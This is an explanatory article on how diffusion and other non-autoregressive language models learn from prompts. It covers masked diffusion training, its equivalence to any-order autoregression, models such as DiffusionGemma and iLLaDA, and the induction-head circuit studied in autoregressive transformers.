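# How Non-Autoregressive Language Models Learn from Their Prompts: What Transfers from Induction Heads

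## What are in-context learning and non-autoregressive generation?

A language model is a neural network that estimates how likely each possible token, a word or piece of a word, is at a given place in a text. Nearly all well-known language models are autoregressive, meaning they generate text one token at a time and predict each token only from the tokens before it. Non-autoregressive models, a smaller family, predict tokens at many positions at once and can use the text on both sides of each position. The main ones today are diffusion language models, which start from placeholders or noise and refine the text over several passes.

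Autoregressive and non-autoregressive models both respond to their prompts. A model usually does a task better when its prompt includes a few worked examples, even though its weights (the numbers set by training) don't change. Researchers call this in-context learning. Most of what they know about how it works comes from autoregressive models, especially from induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. How much of this applies to non-autoregressive models depends first on what the two kinds of model have in common.

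### Two senses of in-context learning

The phrase "in-context learning" has two meanings, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes. The better-known one is few-shot learning, which drew wide attention with GPT-3. A prompt contains several solved examples of a task, followed by an unsolved one. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) gives this example: hello → bonjour, thank you → merci, goodbye →. A model that continues with "au revoir" has picked up the relation within each pair. The amount of learning is how much better the model does with the examples than without them.

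The other meaning concerns loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Loss tends to fall further into a document, because names, topic and style are by then established. Olsson and colleagues scored this as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. In their models with more than one layer, the gap started under 0.15 nats and widened abruptly, early in training, to about 0.4 nats. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the right token's probability is, on a geometric average, about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. They picked the two positions somewhat arbitrarily but report that other choices lead to the same conclusions.

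The loss-based sense is much broader. Lampinen and colleagues argue that any set of sequences in which context non-trivially lowers the loss elicits some kind of in-context learning, and that few-shot learning is the narrow case where the context is made up of parallel pairs. Following an instruction also counts as in-context learning in this sense, as does working out what "it" refers to in a sentence about a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase.

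Both measures can mislead. The loss score doesn't distinguish between different uses of context, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge. It can also stay flat while the underlying mechanisms change, since the loss at token 50 keeps improving during training. Few-shot accuracy may sometimes show only that the examples cued a task the model learned in training. Lampinen and colleagues cite work by Min and others in which models still performed accurately when given prompts with random answers.

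Another problem with the loss score is that it assumes a reading order, which a model that reads in both directions doesn't have. If the model can use text on either side of a gap, the 500th token has no more context than the 50th. *Induction in Both Directions* (Catruna and Radoi, 2026) therefore compares the log probability of a hidden token in a prompt that contains useful material with its log probability in a control prompt that doesn't. The result is again in nats, and the method works for both families.

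### Predicting the next token

An autoregressive model defines the probability of a text $x$ of $L$ tokens as a product with one factor per token, as Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, set out:

$$p_\theta(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{L}p_\theta\big(x^i\mid x^{<i}\big)$$

Here $x^i$ is the $i$-th token, $x^{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before it and $\theta$ for the weights. Take the sentence "The bank raised rates on Monday" and count each word as one token. Its probability is

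p(The) × p(bank | The) × p(raised | The bank) × p(rates | The bank raised) × p(on | The bank raised rates) × p(Monday | The bank raised rates on).

This is the chain rule of probability, so the product involves no approximation. Training lowers the sum of the six negative logarithms.

A transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, enforces the left-to-right rule with a causal attention mask, which stops each position from using anything to its right. (This mask is unrelated to the mask token below.) Because of this rule, a single pass over a finished sentence yields all six predictions, which makes training efficient. Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, credits the success of large language models to this approach. Generation still takes one pass per token, but because earlier positions never depend on later ones, the network can store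 and reuse its intermediate results for them, which is called KV caching.

The drawback shows in the second factor, where the model has to predict "bank" from "The" alone, even though "raised rates" would have narrowed the choice greatly.

### Predicting hidden tokens

A masked diffusion model trains on a different exercise. Nie and colleagues describe it for LLaDA, their diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. For each training text they draw a noise level $t$ at random between 0 and 1. They then replace each token, independently and with probability $t$, by the placeholder [MASK]. A transformer without a causal attention mask takes in the damaged text, so that every position can draw on every other, and outputs a prediction for all the hidden tokens at once. The loss is

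$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\in H}-\log p_\theta(x_0^i\mid x_t)\Big]$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean text, $x_t$ is the damaged text and $H$ is the set of hidden positions. The sum runs only over $H$, so visible tokens contribute nothing to it. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts, noise levels and random choices of which positions to hide.

Suppose the draw for the example sentence is $t=0.5$ and chance hides the second, fourth and sixth tokens:

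The [MASK] raised [MASK] on [MASK]

Suppose the network gives "bank" a probability of 0.2, "rates" 0.5 and "Monday" 0.1 (invented figures). The negative logarithms are 1.61, 0.69 and 2.30, which add up to about 4.61 nats, and multiplying by the weight $1/t=2$ gives 9.21. The network makes all three predictions from the same visible words, "The", "raised" and "on". It can't use "rates" to predict "Monday", because "rates" is hidden too.

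The weight $1/t$ makes a sentence count equally, on average, at every noise level. At $t=1/6$, the procedure hides an average of one of the six tokens and multiplies its loss by 6. At $t=1$, it hides all six and multiplies their losses by 1. In both cases, the sentence counts as six predictions on average. *Trion-1* (2026), which describes a diffusion model for language and proteins, still uses this formula.

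The autoregressive loss is the exact negative log-likelihood of the text, whereas the diffusion loss is only an upper bound on it. Nie and colleagues warn that the two losses are therefore not directly comparable.

To generate text, LLaDA starts from the prompt followed by a chosen number of mask tokens. In each denoising step from a noise level $t$ to a lower level $s$, the network predicts every masked token, and the procedure then re-masks a share $s/t$ of those predictions. With four masks and two steps, the first step keeps about two tokens and the second fills in the rest. In principle, the procedure should choose which predictions to re-mask at random. Nie and colleagues also tried re-masking the least confident ones, which works well in practice. The prompt stays visible throughout generation. They likewise masked only response tokens when they fine-tuned the model to follow instructions.

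Filling several positions in one step can produce tokens that don't fit together. *Self-Speculative Masked Diffusions* (2025) explains that the predictive distribution is factorised, meaning that the sampler draws each token separately given the visible text. In "The bank [MASK] [MASK] on Monday", both "raised rates" and "closed early" fit, but separate draws can also produce "closed rates". Revealing one token per step avoids this, but it requires as many passes as an autoregressive model. Each pass also takes more compute, because attention in both directions prevents KV caching (*Esoteric Language Models*, 2025).

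### Uniform noise, blocks and BERT

Masking is one of several ways to damage text. In the general form given by Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues (2024) in *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models*, each token is kept with probability $\alpha_t$ and otherwise replaced by a draw from a noise distribution $\pi$. If $\pi$ always gives the mask token, this is masked diffusion. If $\pi$ gives every word in the vocabulary the same chance, it is uniform-noise diffusion, and the example sentence might become "The bank seven rates on purple". Nothing marks the damaged positions, so the network has to judge whether each token belongs. A token can also change again later in generation, whereas under plain masking a revealed token stays fixed. Masking has mostly given better results. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) credits it with the best perplexity (the exponential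 of the average loss, so lower is better) among diffusion models that work on discrete tokens. Other diffusion models represent tokens as vectors and add Gaussian noise to them, as image generators do. According to Dieleman, that approach almost vanished after 2023, when one such model turned out to need 64 times the training compute of an autoregressive one, but it has recently begun to return.

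Block-wise generation combines features of the two families. The sampler divides the response into blocks, produces them from left to right, and runs diffusion inside each one. With blocks of three tokens, the example sentence would appear as "The bank raised" and then "rates on Monday". LLaDA can work this way after fine-tuning, with no change to the network. While it fills the first block, the later positions are all masks. Other designs build the blocks into attention. Guide Labs' *Causal Diffusion Language Models* describes a model with block-causal attention, in which a position can use only its own block and earlier ones. How much a diffusion model gains from reading in both directions thus depends on both its training and its sampling method. Outside the prompt, a model that generates blocks in order rarely has any real text to the right of the current block.

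Training a model to predict hidden words predates diffusion language models. BERT, a masked language model from 2018, learned to fill in hidden tokens using the context on both sides, but its training hid a fixed share of tokens, while masked diffusion hides a random share. Sahoo and colleagues show that the masked diffusion loss is a weighted average of BERT-style losses over different shares. Varying the share makes the network a model of whole texts, because it trains on everything from one missing word to a fully hidden text, and generation passes through all of those states. Nie and colleagues add that only the random share gives the bound on likelihood, and they expect in-context learning to follow naturally from having a proper generative model. The bound doesn't establish that last step, which remains a conjecture.

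### Is masked diffusion autoregressive after all?

Ou, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data*, proved that the masked diffusion objective is equivalent to that of an any-order autoregressive model. Such a model draws a random order of the positions and predicts the tokens one after another in that order:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AO}}(x_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_{l=1}^{L}-\log p_\theta\big(x_0^{\pi(l)}\mid x_0^{\pi(<l)}\big)$$

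In this formula, $\pi$ is an order of the token positions (no longer a noise distribution), $\pi(l)$ is the $l$-th position in that order, and $\pi(<l)$ are the positions that come earlier in the order. All orders are equally likely. Six tokens have 720 possible orders, including left to right.

We can check the match on a single prediction, that of "bank" when exactly "The", "raised" and "on" are visible. In masked diffusion, this pattern has probability $t^3(1-t)^3$ at noise level $t$, since three tokens must be masked and three must stay visible. Multiplying by the weight $1/t$ and averaging over all $t$ from 0 to 1 gives $\int_0^1 t^2(1-t)^3\,dt = 1/60$. The same prediction occurs in 12 of the 720 possible orders of the six words, because the three visible words must come first, in any of 6 arrangements, then "bank", then the other two words in either of 2 arrangements. This fraction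 is also 1/60. The same agreement holds for every token and every set of visible words, so the two losses are the same average. The calculation also shows why the network doesn't need $t$ as an input, since the best prediction depends on which tokens are visible and not on the noise level that hid the others.

This view also explains the bound. The probability of a sentence under such a model is a sum over all the orders in which its tokens could have been generated. An exact loss would use the logarithm of that sum, but the training loss averages the logarithm over orders instead. By Jensen's inequality, the result is never lower than the true loss. *DUEL* (2026) extends the idea to steps that reveal several tokens together by treating generation as an ordered partition, which is a sequence of groups of positions. For six tokens, this increases the number of possible generation orders from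 720 to 4,683.

Garg, Kohli and Sarawagi (2025), in *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Learned-Order Autoregressive Models*, extend the argument by giving each position its own noise schedule, so that some positions tend to be masked earlier than others. The loss then splits into autoregressive losses over different orders. The schedules determine how often each order occurs, and training can adjust them. The mathematics is general, but they tested it only on tabular data, with networks of about 86,000 parameters. Learned schedules lowered validation loss on four of six datasets but did not significantly improve the quality of the generated data. Whether a language model would benefit from learning an order this way is still an open question. They also identify a mismatch in ordinary masked diffusion, where training weighs all orders equally but the usual sampling methods favour particular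 ones, such as the most confident token first.

The label "non-autoregressive" is wrong for masked diffusion if "autoregressive" means that a model builds a text from conditional probabilities, one token given others. In practice, most researchers use "autoregressive" to mean left to right, and in that sense the label is still useful. IESL's *diffusion/denoising LLMs*, the page of a working group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, uses "non-autoregressive" for masked diffusion, insertion and editing, and contrasts them with models that write strictly in one direction. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) treats the order of prediction as the main difference between autoregressive and diffusion models, and its experiments vary only that order while keeping the architecture and data fixed.

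The equivalence is of limited use for studying in-context learning because it concerns the training objective, and two networks can reach the same loss through quite different internal mechanisms. It is still reasonable to expect that a mechanism for copying from earlier text would help a masked model too, since left-to-right prediction is one of the orders it trains on. But the same weights must also handle the other orders, including those where the useful text lies to the right. We can only learn how the networks manage both by examining their internals.

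### The vocabulary of circuit analysis

Circuit analysis tries to explain a network's behaviour by identifying the parts that produce it and the connections between them. The standard terms come from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which studied small autoregressive transformers. The terms apply to diffusion models with little change.

At each position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It begins as a representation of the token there, and every layer adds its output to it. Later layers read from the total. Attention heads, of which each layer has several, move information between positions. From the residual stream $x_i$ at each position a head computes three vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, turns the scores into weights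 $A_{ij}$ that add up to 1, and writes the weighted sum of values back:

$$A_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j(q_i\cdot k_j),\qquad h_i=W_O\sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j$$

The query and key determine where the head attends, and the value and output matrix $W_O$ determine what information it retrieves from there. In an autoregressive model, $j$ ranges only up to $i$, while in a masked diffusion model it ranges over the whole text.

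A two-layer masked model could complete "The bank raised [MASK] on Monday" as follows. The mask token is the same wherever it occurs, so its embedding holds no information about the missing word. A head in the first layer attends from the mask to its left neighbour and writes "raised" into the residual stream at the mask position. A head in the second layer forms its query from that stream, so the query matches the key of the subject of "raised", which is "bank". The value from "bank" then increases the probability of "rates".

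The first head's output affects the second head's query, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-composition. If an earlier head had instead written something at the position of "bank" that made the key there match the query, that would be K-composition. In V-composition, an earlier head's output feeds into the later head's value, so it changes the information the later head moves but not where that head attends.

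An explanation like this needs to be tested. One test is ablation, which means removing a component and measuring how much worse the prediction gets. Some researchers delete a head's output, while Catruna and Radoi replace it with its average over control prompts, which removes only what is specific to this prompt. If ablating the first head cut the probability of "rates" from 0.6 to 0.1, its log-probability would have fallen by about 1.8 nats. The losses from ablating different heads can't simply be added, because two heads may feed the same later step.

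Activation patching is more specific. We run the model a second time on "The farmer raised [MASK] on Monday", where "cattle" is a better guess. We then copy the residual stream at "farmer" from that run into the same place in the first run, changing nothing else. If the prediction moves from "rates" towards "cattle", the copied vector carries information that the model uses.

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read some fact off the residual stream, such as whether the sentence concerns finance. It is a weaker test than patching because a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Catruna and Radoi therefore used both. Their probe recovered the share of masked tokens in the whole text from the residual stream at a single position, and changing the stream along the corresponding direction altered how spread out the model's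 predictions were.

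## Which non-autoregressive language models are in use?

As of December 2026, anyone can buy access to a diffusion language model or download one, but such models are still a small minority. Inception sells the Mercury models, Google DeepMind has released DiffusionGemma, and researchers at Renmin University, ByteDance and Ant Group have published successors to LLaDA. GPT, Claude, Qwen and nearly all other well-known models are autoregressive, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance's "iLLaDA" is a diffusion language model that keeps up with Qwen2.5*. Dieleman said the same in August 2026.

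### How DiffusionGemma works

Google DeepMind released DiffusionGemma on 10 June 2026 with open weights, so anyone can run and inspect it. In their launch post, *DiffusionGemma*, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) put its speed at up to four times that of ordinary generation. The fullest account is Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026).

The team built the model from Gemma 4 26B A4B, a finished autoregressive model with about 25 billion parameters, instead of training one from scratch. Gemma 4 26B A4B is a mixture of experts: each token passes through only a few of the network's many sub-networks, so about 3.8 billion parameters are active at a time. The conversion used less than 10% as many training tokens as Gemma 4. In the first stage, the model learned to restore blocks of 256 tokens in which random tokens had replaced part of the text. The second stage combined reinforcement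 learning with training to reach good answers in fewer steps, which raised the output from 5 tokens per pass to nearly 20.

DiffusionGemma uses the same weights as both an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processes the prompt under a causal attention mask, exactly as Gemma 4 would, and stores the keys and values. The decoder works on a "canvas" of 256 positions, initially filled with random tokens. Each canvas position can attend to the whole canvas and to the stored prompt. When the canvas is finished, the encoder processes it from left to right and adds its keys and values to the store. The decoder then starts the next canvas.

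At every denoising step, the network predicts all 256 tokens. The sampler then ranks the positions by entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one token has all the probability. Starting with the most certain position, it accepts each one as long as the entropies of those before it add up to no more than 0.1. Suppose a canvas had only five positions, with entropies of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.40 and 2.10. The first three add up to 0.09, so the sampler also accepts the fourth. The first four add up to 0.49, so the fifth gets a new random token. As is usual with uniform noise, later steps can still change accepted tokens.

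The network also carries information from one step to the next, through a method called self-conditioning. It uses its previous probabilities to compute a weighted average of token embeddings, passes that through a small extra network and adds the result to the embeddings on the canvas (*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, 2026). A position that has just received a random token can therefore still contain information about the earlier guess. This complicates circuit analysis, because the residual stream there no longer starts from the visible token alone.

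### What the speed costs

The speed advantage comes from using arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle. When a model writes one token per pass for one user, the graphics processor spends most of its time moving weights out of memory. A DiffusionGemma pass handles 256 positions but takes only 3.2 times as long as a pass that writes one token. Filling a 256-token canvas typically takes about 12 denoising steps and one encoding pass. At 13.56 milliseconds per pass, those 13 passes produce about 1,450 tokens per second on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. Google's average over seven benchmarks is 1,479, which the abstract rounds to 1,500.

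Google's tests also measure the loss of quality. The table gives scores with "thinking" switched on, so the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The middle column shows DiffusionGemma generating text from left to right like an ordinary Gemma, which its weights still allow.

| | DiffusionGemma, diffusion | DiffusionGemma, left to right | Gemma 4 26B A4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
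| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| BigBench EH (hard reasoning) | 47.6 | 59.1 | 64.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| Tokens per second, one H100 | 1,479 | 204 | 303 |

The speed for Gemma 4 was measured with multi-token prediction, which drafts a few tokens ahead and then checks them. Without it, Gemma 4 also runs at 204 tokens per second.

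In diffusion mode, DiffusionGemma scores below Gemma 4 on all 20 benchmarks in the technical report, though the difference is negligible on easy ones like GSM8K. On AIME, switching the same weights to left-to-right generation (middle column) recovers 15 of the 19 lost points, which suggests that the model kept most of its ability through conversion and that most of the loss comes from diffusion sampling. On LiveCodeBench, the switch recovers only about 2 of 8 points. The second training stage also made the answers shorter, which complicates these comparisons because longer reasoning often raises scores. Over the seven benchmarks used for the speed average, DiffusionGemma wrote about 4,000 tokens per answer in diffusion mode and 5,200 from left to right, while Gemma 4 wrote 7,200.

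The speed advantage also depends on having few users. With many requests to process together, an autoregressive model keeps the chip busy too, and from about 32 simultaneous requests it produces more tokens in total. The DiffusionGemma team had not tuned their software for large batches, so this threshold may change. *One Block Ahead* (2026), which speeds up DiffusionGemma further, also reports results for one request at a time, where the advantage over autoregressive decoding is greatest. The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise* reports that DiffusionGemma can increase costs in busy cloud services, and Google still recommends Gemma 4 where quality matters most.

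Among the diffusion models in the technical report, DiffusionGemma's closest rival is Mercury 2, which Inception released in early 2026. With high reasoning effort, Mercury 2 scored 91.7 on AIME and 79.4 on LiveCodeBench, well above DiffusionGemma, at an estimated 600 tokens per second. Google measured that speed through a public interface, on hardware it did not control, so the ratio between it and DiffusionGemma's speed is only a rough guide to the relative speed of the models themselves.

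### Diffusion models trained from scratch

DiffusionGemma inherited its abilities from Gemma 4, so we can't use it to judge how capable a model can become through diffusion training alone. iLLaDA is better evidence because it was trained from scratch. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes this successor to LLaDA, which has the same masked diffusion objective and a similar size of 8 billion parameters. It was trained on 12 trillion tokens, compared with 2.3 trillion for LLaDA.

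Before instruction tuning, iLLaDA averages 63.9 on eight benchmarks, against 63.3 for Qwen2.5 7B, an autoregressive model trained on 18 trillion tokens. After instruction tuning, iLLaDA falls behind, averaging 67.1 on seven benchmarks against 77.1 for Qwen2.5. Most of the difference is in mathematics and code. On the MATH benchmark, iLLaDA-Instruct scores 56.7 and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scores 75.5. Nie, Min and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to reinforcement learning, which Qwen2.5 received and iLLaDA did not. This explanation is plausible because the two base models score about the same, but the researchers have not yet tested it. They also acknowledge that the comparison is not fully matched.

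The same tables include Dream 7B, which its makers converted from Qwen2.5 by training it on about 0.6 trillion more tokens. Its base model averages 61.4, which is 2.5 points below iLLaDA's, and its instruction-tuned model averages 60.2, which is 6.9 points below. Starting from a strong autoregressive model evidently saves a great deal of training, but it doesn't guarantee a better diffusion model.

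LLaDA MoE v2 is larger, a mixture of experts with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (*LLaDA MoE v2*, 2026) trained it from scratch on 23.5 trillion tokens. Its base version averages 58.6 on 15 benchmarks. Qwen3 30B-A3B, an autoregressive model of the same size trained on 36 trillion tokens, averages 64.4, calculated from the scores listed in the paper. SDAR Sci, a diffusion model converted from Qwen3, averages 54.8.

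After instruction tuning without reinforcement learning, LLaDA MoE v2 scores 30.0 on the 2024 AIME and 80.0 on MATH, compared with 32.8 and 89.8 for Qwen3. It scores slightly higher than Qwen3 on MultiPL-E, a programming test. The Qwen3 figures are for its mode without extended reasoning, so they understate what Qwen3 can do. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024 and Qwen3 from 2025. These results therefore put diffusion models trained from scratch near mid-sized autoregressive models that are one to two years old, and well below the current flagships.

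### Released models and used models

A model with open weights can be studied even if nobody relies on it. The papers on iLLaDA and LLaDA MoE v2 report benchmark results but no deployments. DiffusionGemma shows early signs of use. Its technical report mentions multilingual speech recognition and drafting radiology reports, both within weeks of release. *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes a speech recogniser built on DiffusionGemma without changing its weights. These examples show that developers can build on the model, but not how many people use the results.

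Only Inception claims use on a commercial scale. In September 2026, its *Introducing Mercury 2.5* reported that thousands of developers used Mercury 2 and dozens of enterprises ran it in production, and named two of those enterprises. OpenCall uses Mercury in telephone agents, with a median response time of about 170 milliseconds. Augment Code, which makes programming tools, uses it to condense long sessions, which now takes 27 seconds instead of about 150. These are supporting tasks where speed matters, and in Augment Code's case other models may still do the main work. All of this information comes from Inception and its customers.

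Mercury 3 followed on 19 October. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports a speed of 1,068 tokens per second and a context of a million tokens. It also claims better results than GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, which are optimised for speed and are not their makers' strongest models. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Inception's Mercury 3* that the benchmark results are Inception's own. The company describes Mercury 3 as more than 40 times larger than Mercury 1, but its launch post doesn't give the parameter count, type of noise or attention pattern. The weights are not public either, so outsiders can test how Mercury responds to a prompt but can't trace the computation that produces the response.

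Little public information exists about how flagship models generate text. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) introduces Gemini 4 Neon, Carbon and Hydrogen by describing their uses, speed and reasoning, but doesn't explain how they generate text. Before DiffusionGemma, Google showed an experimental model called Gemini Diffusion, which did about as well on benchmarks as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model. This shows that Google is interested in diffusion research, but it isn't evidence that any flagship uses diffusion. The safest assumption is that the flagships are autoregressive, like nearly all other language models.

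### Three choices that matter for circuits

Whether a finding about one model's circuits could apply to another depends on three design choices: the type of noise, the attention pattern, and whether the makers trained the model from scratch or converted an existing one.

| Model | Noise | Attention | Can prompt tokens use the text being generated? | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Mask | Whole text | Yes | From scratch |
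| iLLaDA 8B | Mask | Whole text | Yes | From scratch |
| LLaDA MoE v2 | Mask | Whole text | Yes | From scratch |
| Dream 7B | Mask | Whole text | Yes | Converted from Qwen2.5 |
| DiffusionGemma | Random tokens | Causal over the prompt and finished blocks, both directions within the current block | No | Converted from Gemma 4 |
| Mercury 3 | Not stated at launch | Not stated at launch | Not stated at launch | Not stated at launch |

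The type of noise determines what input the network receives at a position it must fill. DiffusionGemma uses a random word there instead of a mask token, and that word could match something in the prompt by chance. A copying mechanism that relies on recognising the mask token would need a different cue in this model.

The attention pattern affects whether the model's representation of the prompt can change during generation. In iLLaDA, prompt tokens attend to the partly generated answer, so their keys and values can change at every denoising step. iLLaDA generates its answers in blocks, but this sets only the order of generation, and prompt tokens can still attend to any answer text generated so far. DiffusionGemma computes the prompt's keys and values once and keeps them fixed.

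Suppose the prompt contains "The bank raised rates on Monday" and the model has to fill a gap just before "on Monday". A model with attention over the whole text could mark "rates" in the prompt as the word before "on", and then search for that mark. DiffusionGemma can't do this because the causal mask prevents the position of "rates" from attending to "on". It can still use the words after the gap, since the canvas allows attention in both directions, but it would have to find the matching place in the prompt another way.

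Models that share an attention pattern can also differ, to a smaller degree, in their instruction tuning. During this stage, LLaDA MoE v2 was always given intact prompts and had to restore only the answers. For iLLaDA, Nie, Min and colleagues masked tokens in both prompts and answers, so the model was also trained to predict missing parts of a prompt from the answer.

A model's origin matters because a converted model starts with its parent's attention heads, including any induction heads, which conversion may preserve or change. A model trained from scratch has to develop its own.

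DiffusionGemma differs from LLaDA in all three respects, and *One Block Ahead* describes it as the only known diffusion language model that combines random-token noise with block-by-block generation. If a circuit found in LLaDA were missing from DiffusionGemma, we couldn't tell which of the three differences was responsible. Dream is a better test of conversion because it has the same noise and attention pattern as LLaDA, although its size and training data differ.

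## How do autoregressive transformers copy from the prompt?

Autoregressive transformers can copy repeated text from the prompt with a circuit that spans two layers. At each position, a previous-token head records the preceding token. In a later layer, an induction head uses these records to find the token that followed the current token last time, and makes it more likely to come next. Elhage and colleagues described this circuit in a two-layer model in 2021. A year later, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. Later experiments confirm that induction heads matter for copying, but suggest that other heads account for most few-shot learning.

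### The induction circuit, step by step

Suppose a prompt stops partway through a repetition:

The bank raised rates on Monday. The bank raised

In the usual notation, A B … A, the token A is "raised" and B is "rates". The circuit makes "rates" a likelier next token in three steps:

1. At "rates", the previous-token head attends one position to the left. It copies information about "raised" into the residual stream at "rates", where it sits alongside the information about "rates" itself.
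2. At the second "raised", the induction head forms a query from the current token. Its key at "rates" reads the copied information about "raised", so the query and the key match and the head attends to "rates".
3. The head's value at "rates" carries the identity of that token, and the output matrix turns this into a higher probability for "rates".

The prompt has nine positions if we count each word as one token and ignore the full stop. If the match gives "rates" an attention score of 6 and the other eight positions score 0 (invented figures), the softmax puts $e^6/(e^6+8)$, or about 98%, of the head's attention on "rates". Once the model has written "rates", the same steps produce "on" and then "Monday", so the circuit can repeat a passage of any length.

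This is K-composition, because the earlier head's output feeds the later head's key. The word "rates" has almost no effect on where the induction head attends, only on what it copies. The rule therefore works for nearly any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

A single layer can't do this. An attention score depends only on the residual streams at the two positions that the head compares, and before any head has acted, the stream at "rates" contains nothing about "raised". A one-layer model could match the second "raised" with the first, since the tokens are identical, but it would then retrieve "raised" again instead of the word after it. Something has to shift the information by one place before the comparison, and heads in the same layer can't read each other's output. (In a model that reads in both directions, a position could also record the token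 after it.)

Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by building the shift into the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head replaces its key at position $j$ with a mixture:

$$k'_j=\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+\big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Training sets $\sigma(\alpha)$ to a value between 0 and 1. If it is 0, the key at "rates" is the key of "raised", and one layer is enough for copying. One-layer models with smeared keys developed the in-context learning that ordinary one-layer models lack, and two-layer models with smeared keys developed it earlier in training than usual.

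The circuit is also visible in the weights of very small models. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer to look up an item's label in a list of item–label pairs. After training, the first layer's attention weights mainly linked each position to the one before it, and the second layer's weights matched the current token with the tokens the first layer had retrieved. They proved that training a simplified version of the model can change its weights in only 19 independent ways, however large the model is. Only three of these grew much: attention to the previous position, matching and copying. The circuit formed slightly faster when they allowed only those three to change. The proof depends on idealised data and weights that start at zero, so it explains how induction heads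 can arise but doesn't establish that they arise this way in large models.

Other circuits can produce the same behaviour. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that some heads in GPT-2 use "pointer arithmetic". An early head at the second "raised" attends to the first and copies its position. A later head then uses that position, moved forward by one, as its query. This is Q-composition, and it depends on the residual stream representing positions.

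Researchers therefore usually identify induction heads by behaviour. They show the model a sequence of random tokens twice, so that nothing learned in training can help, and look for heads that attend to the right earlier token (prefix matching) and raise its probability (copying). Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, score prefix matching for a sequence of $s$ tokens as

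$$\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1}A_{s+i,\,i+1}$$

where $A_{s+i,\,i+1}$ is the attention from the second occurrence of token $i$ to the token that followed its first occurrence. A head that always puts all its attention there scores 1.

### The 2022 case for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. They hypothesized that, besides copying exactly, heads in large models perform a fuzzy version of induction, in which the earlier pair only resembles the current one, and that this accounts for most in-context learning.

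The loss-based score, which compares the loss at tokens 50 and 500, jumped after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, only 1–2% of the way through training for the large models. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window, and the training loss curve had a bump. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, showed none of these changes.

The coincidence in time was one of six lines of evidence. The table shows how strongly Olsson and colleagues thought each supported the claim that induction heads do *most* in-context learning. The small models in the middle column are attention-only, meaning they lack the feed-forward layers that ordinary transformers have.

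| Line of evidence | Small attention-only models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning improves just as induction heads form | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Smeared keys shift both changes together | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | No ablations |
| Some induction heads also translate or match abstract patterns | Not rated | Plausibility |
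| The known mechanism should help prediction and could generalise | Weak, mechanistic | Not rated |
| Large models resemble small ones on every measure | Not rated | Analogy |

The ablations are the best evidence, but they are conclusive only for the smallest models, where induction heads accounted for almost all of the measured in-context learning. For small models with feed-forward layers, Olsson and colleagues called the same evidence only suggestive. For large models they relied mainly on correlations, and they considered it a serious possibility that other kinds of head that depend on composition form in the same window of training and account for more of the in-context learning. They also noted that the mechanism could change later in training even if the in-context learning score stayed constant.

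The examples of abstract behaviour came from the 13-billion-parameter model. One head that copied random sequences also attended to the corresponding words in English, French and German versions of a text. Another attended to earlier lines with the same template as the current one. For "January bird", it mostly attended to "April fish" rather than "grey bird", and on similar problems about 65% of its attention went to the correct positions. These heads do more than copy, but a few examples can't establish how much of a model's in-context learning depends on them.

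After the jump, a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion parameters had about the same score. Large models are much better at few-shot learning, so the score probably measures something other than few-shot learning ability.

### Heads that carry a task

Few-shot learning often requires an answer that isn't in the prompt. After "hot → cold, tall → short, big →", the model should write "small", but an induction head has no "small" to copy. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the heads that carry information about which task the examples demonstrate.

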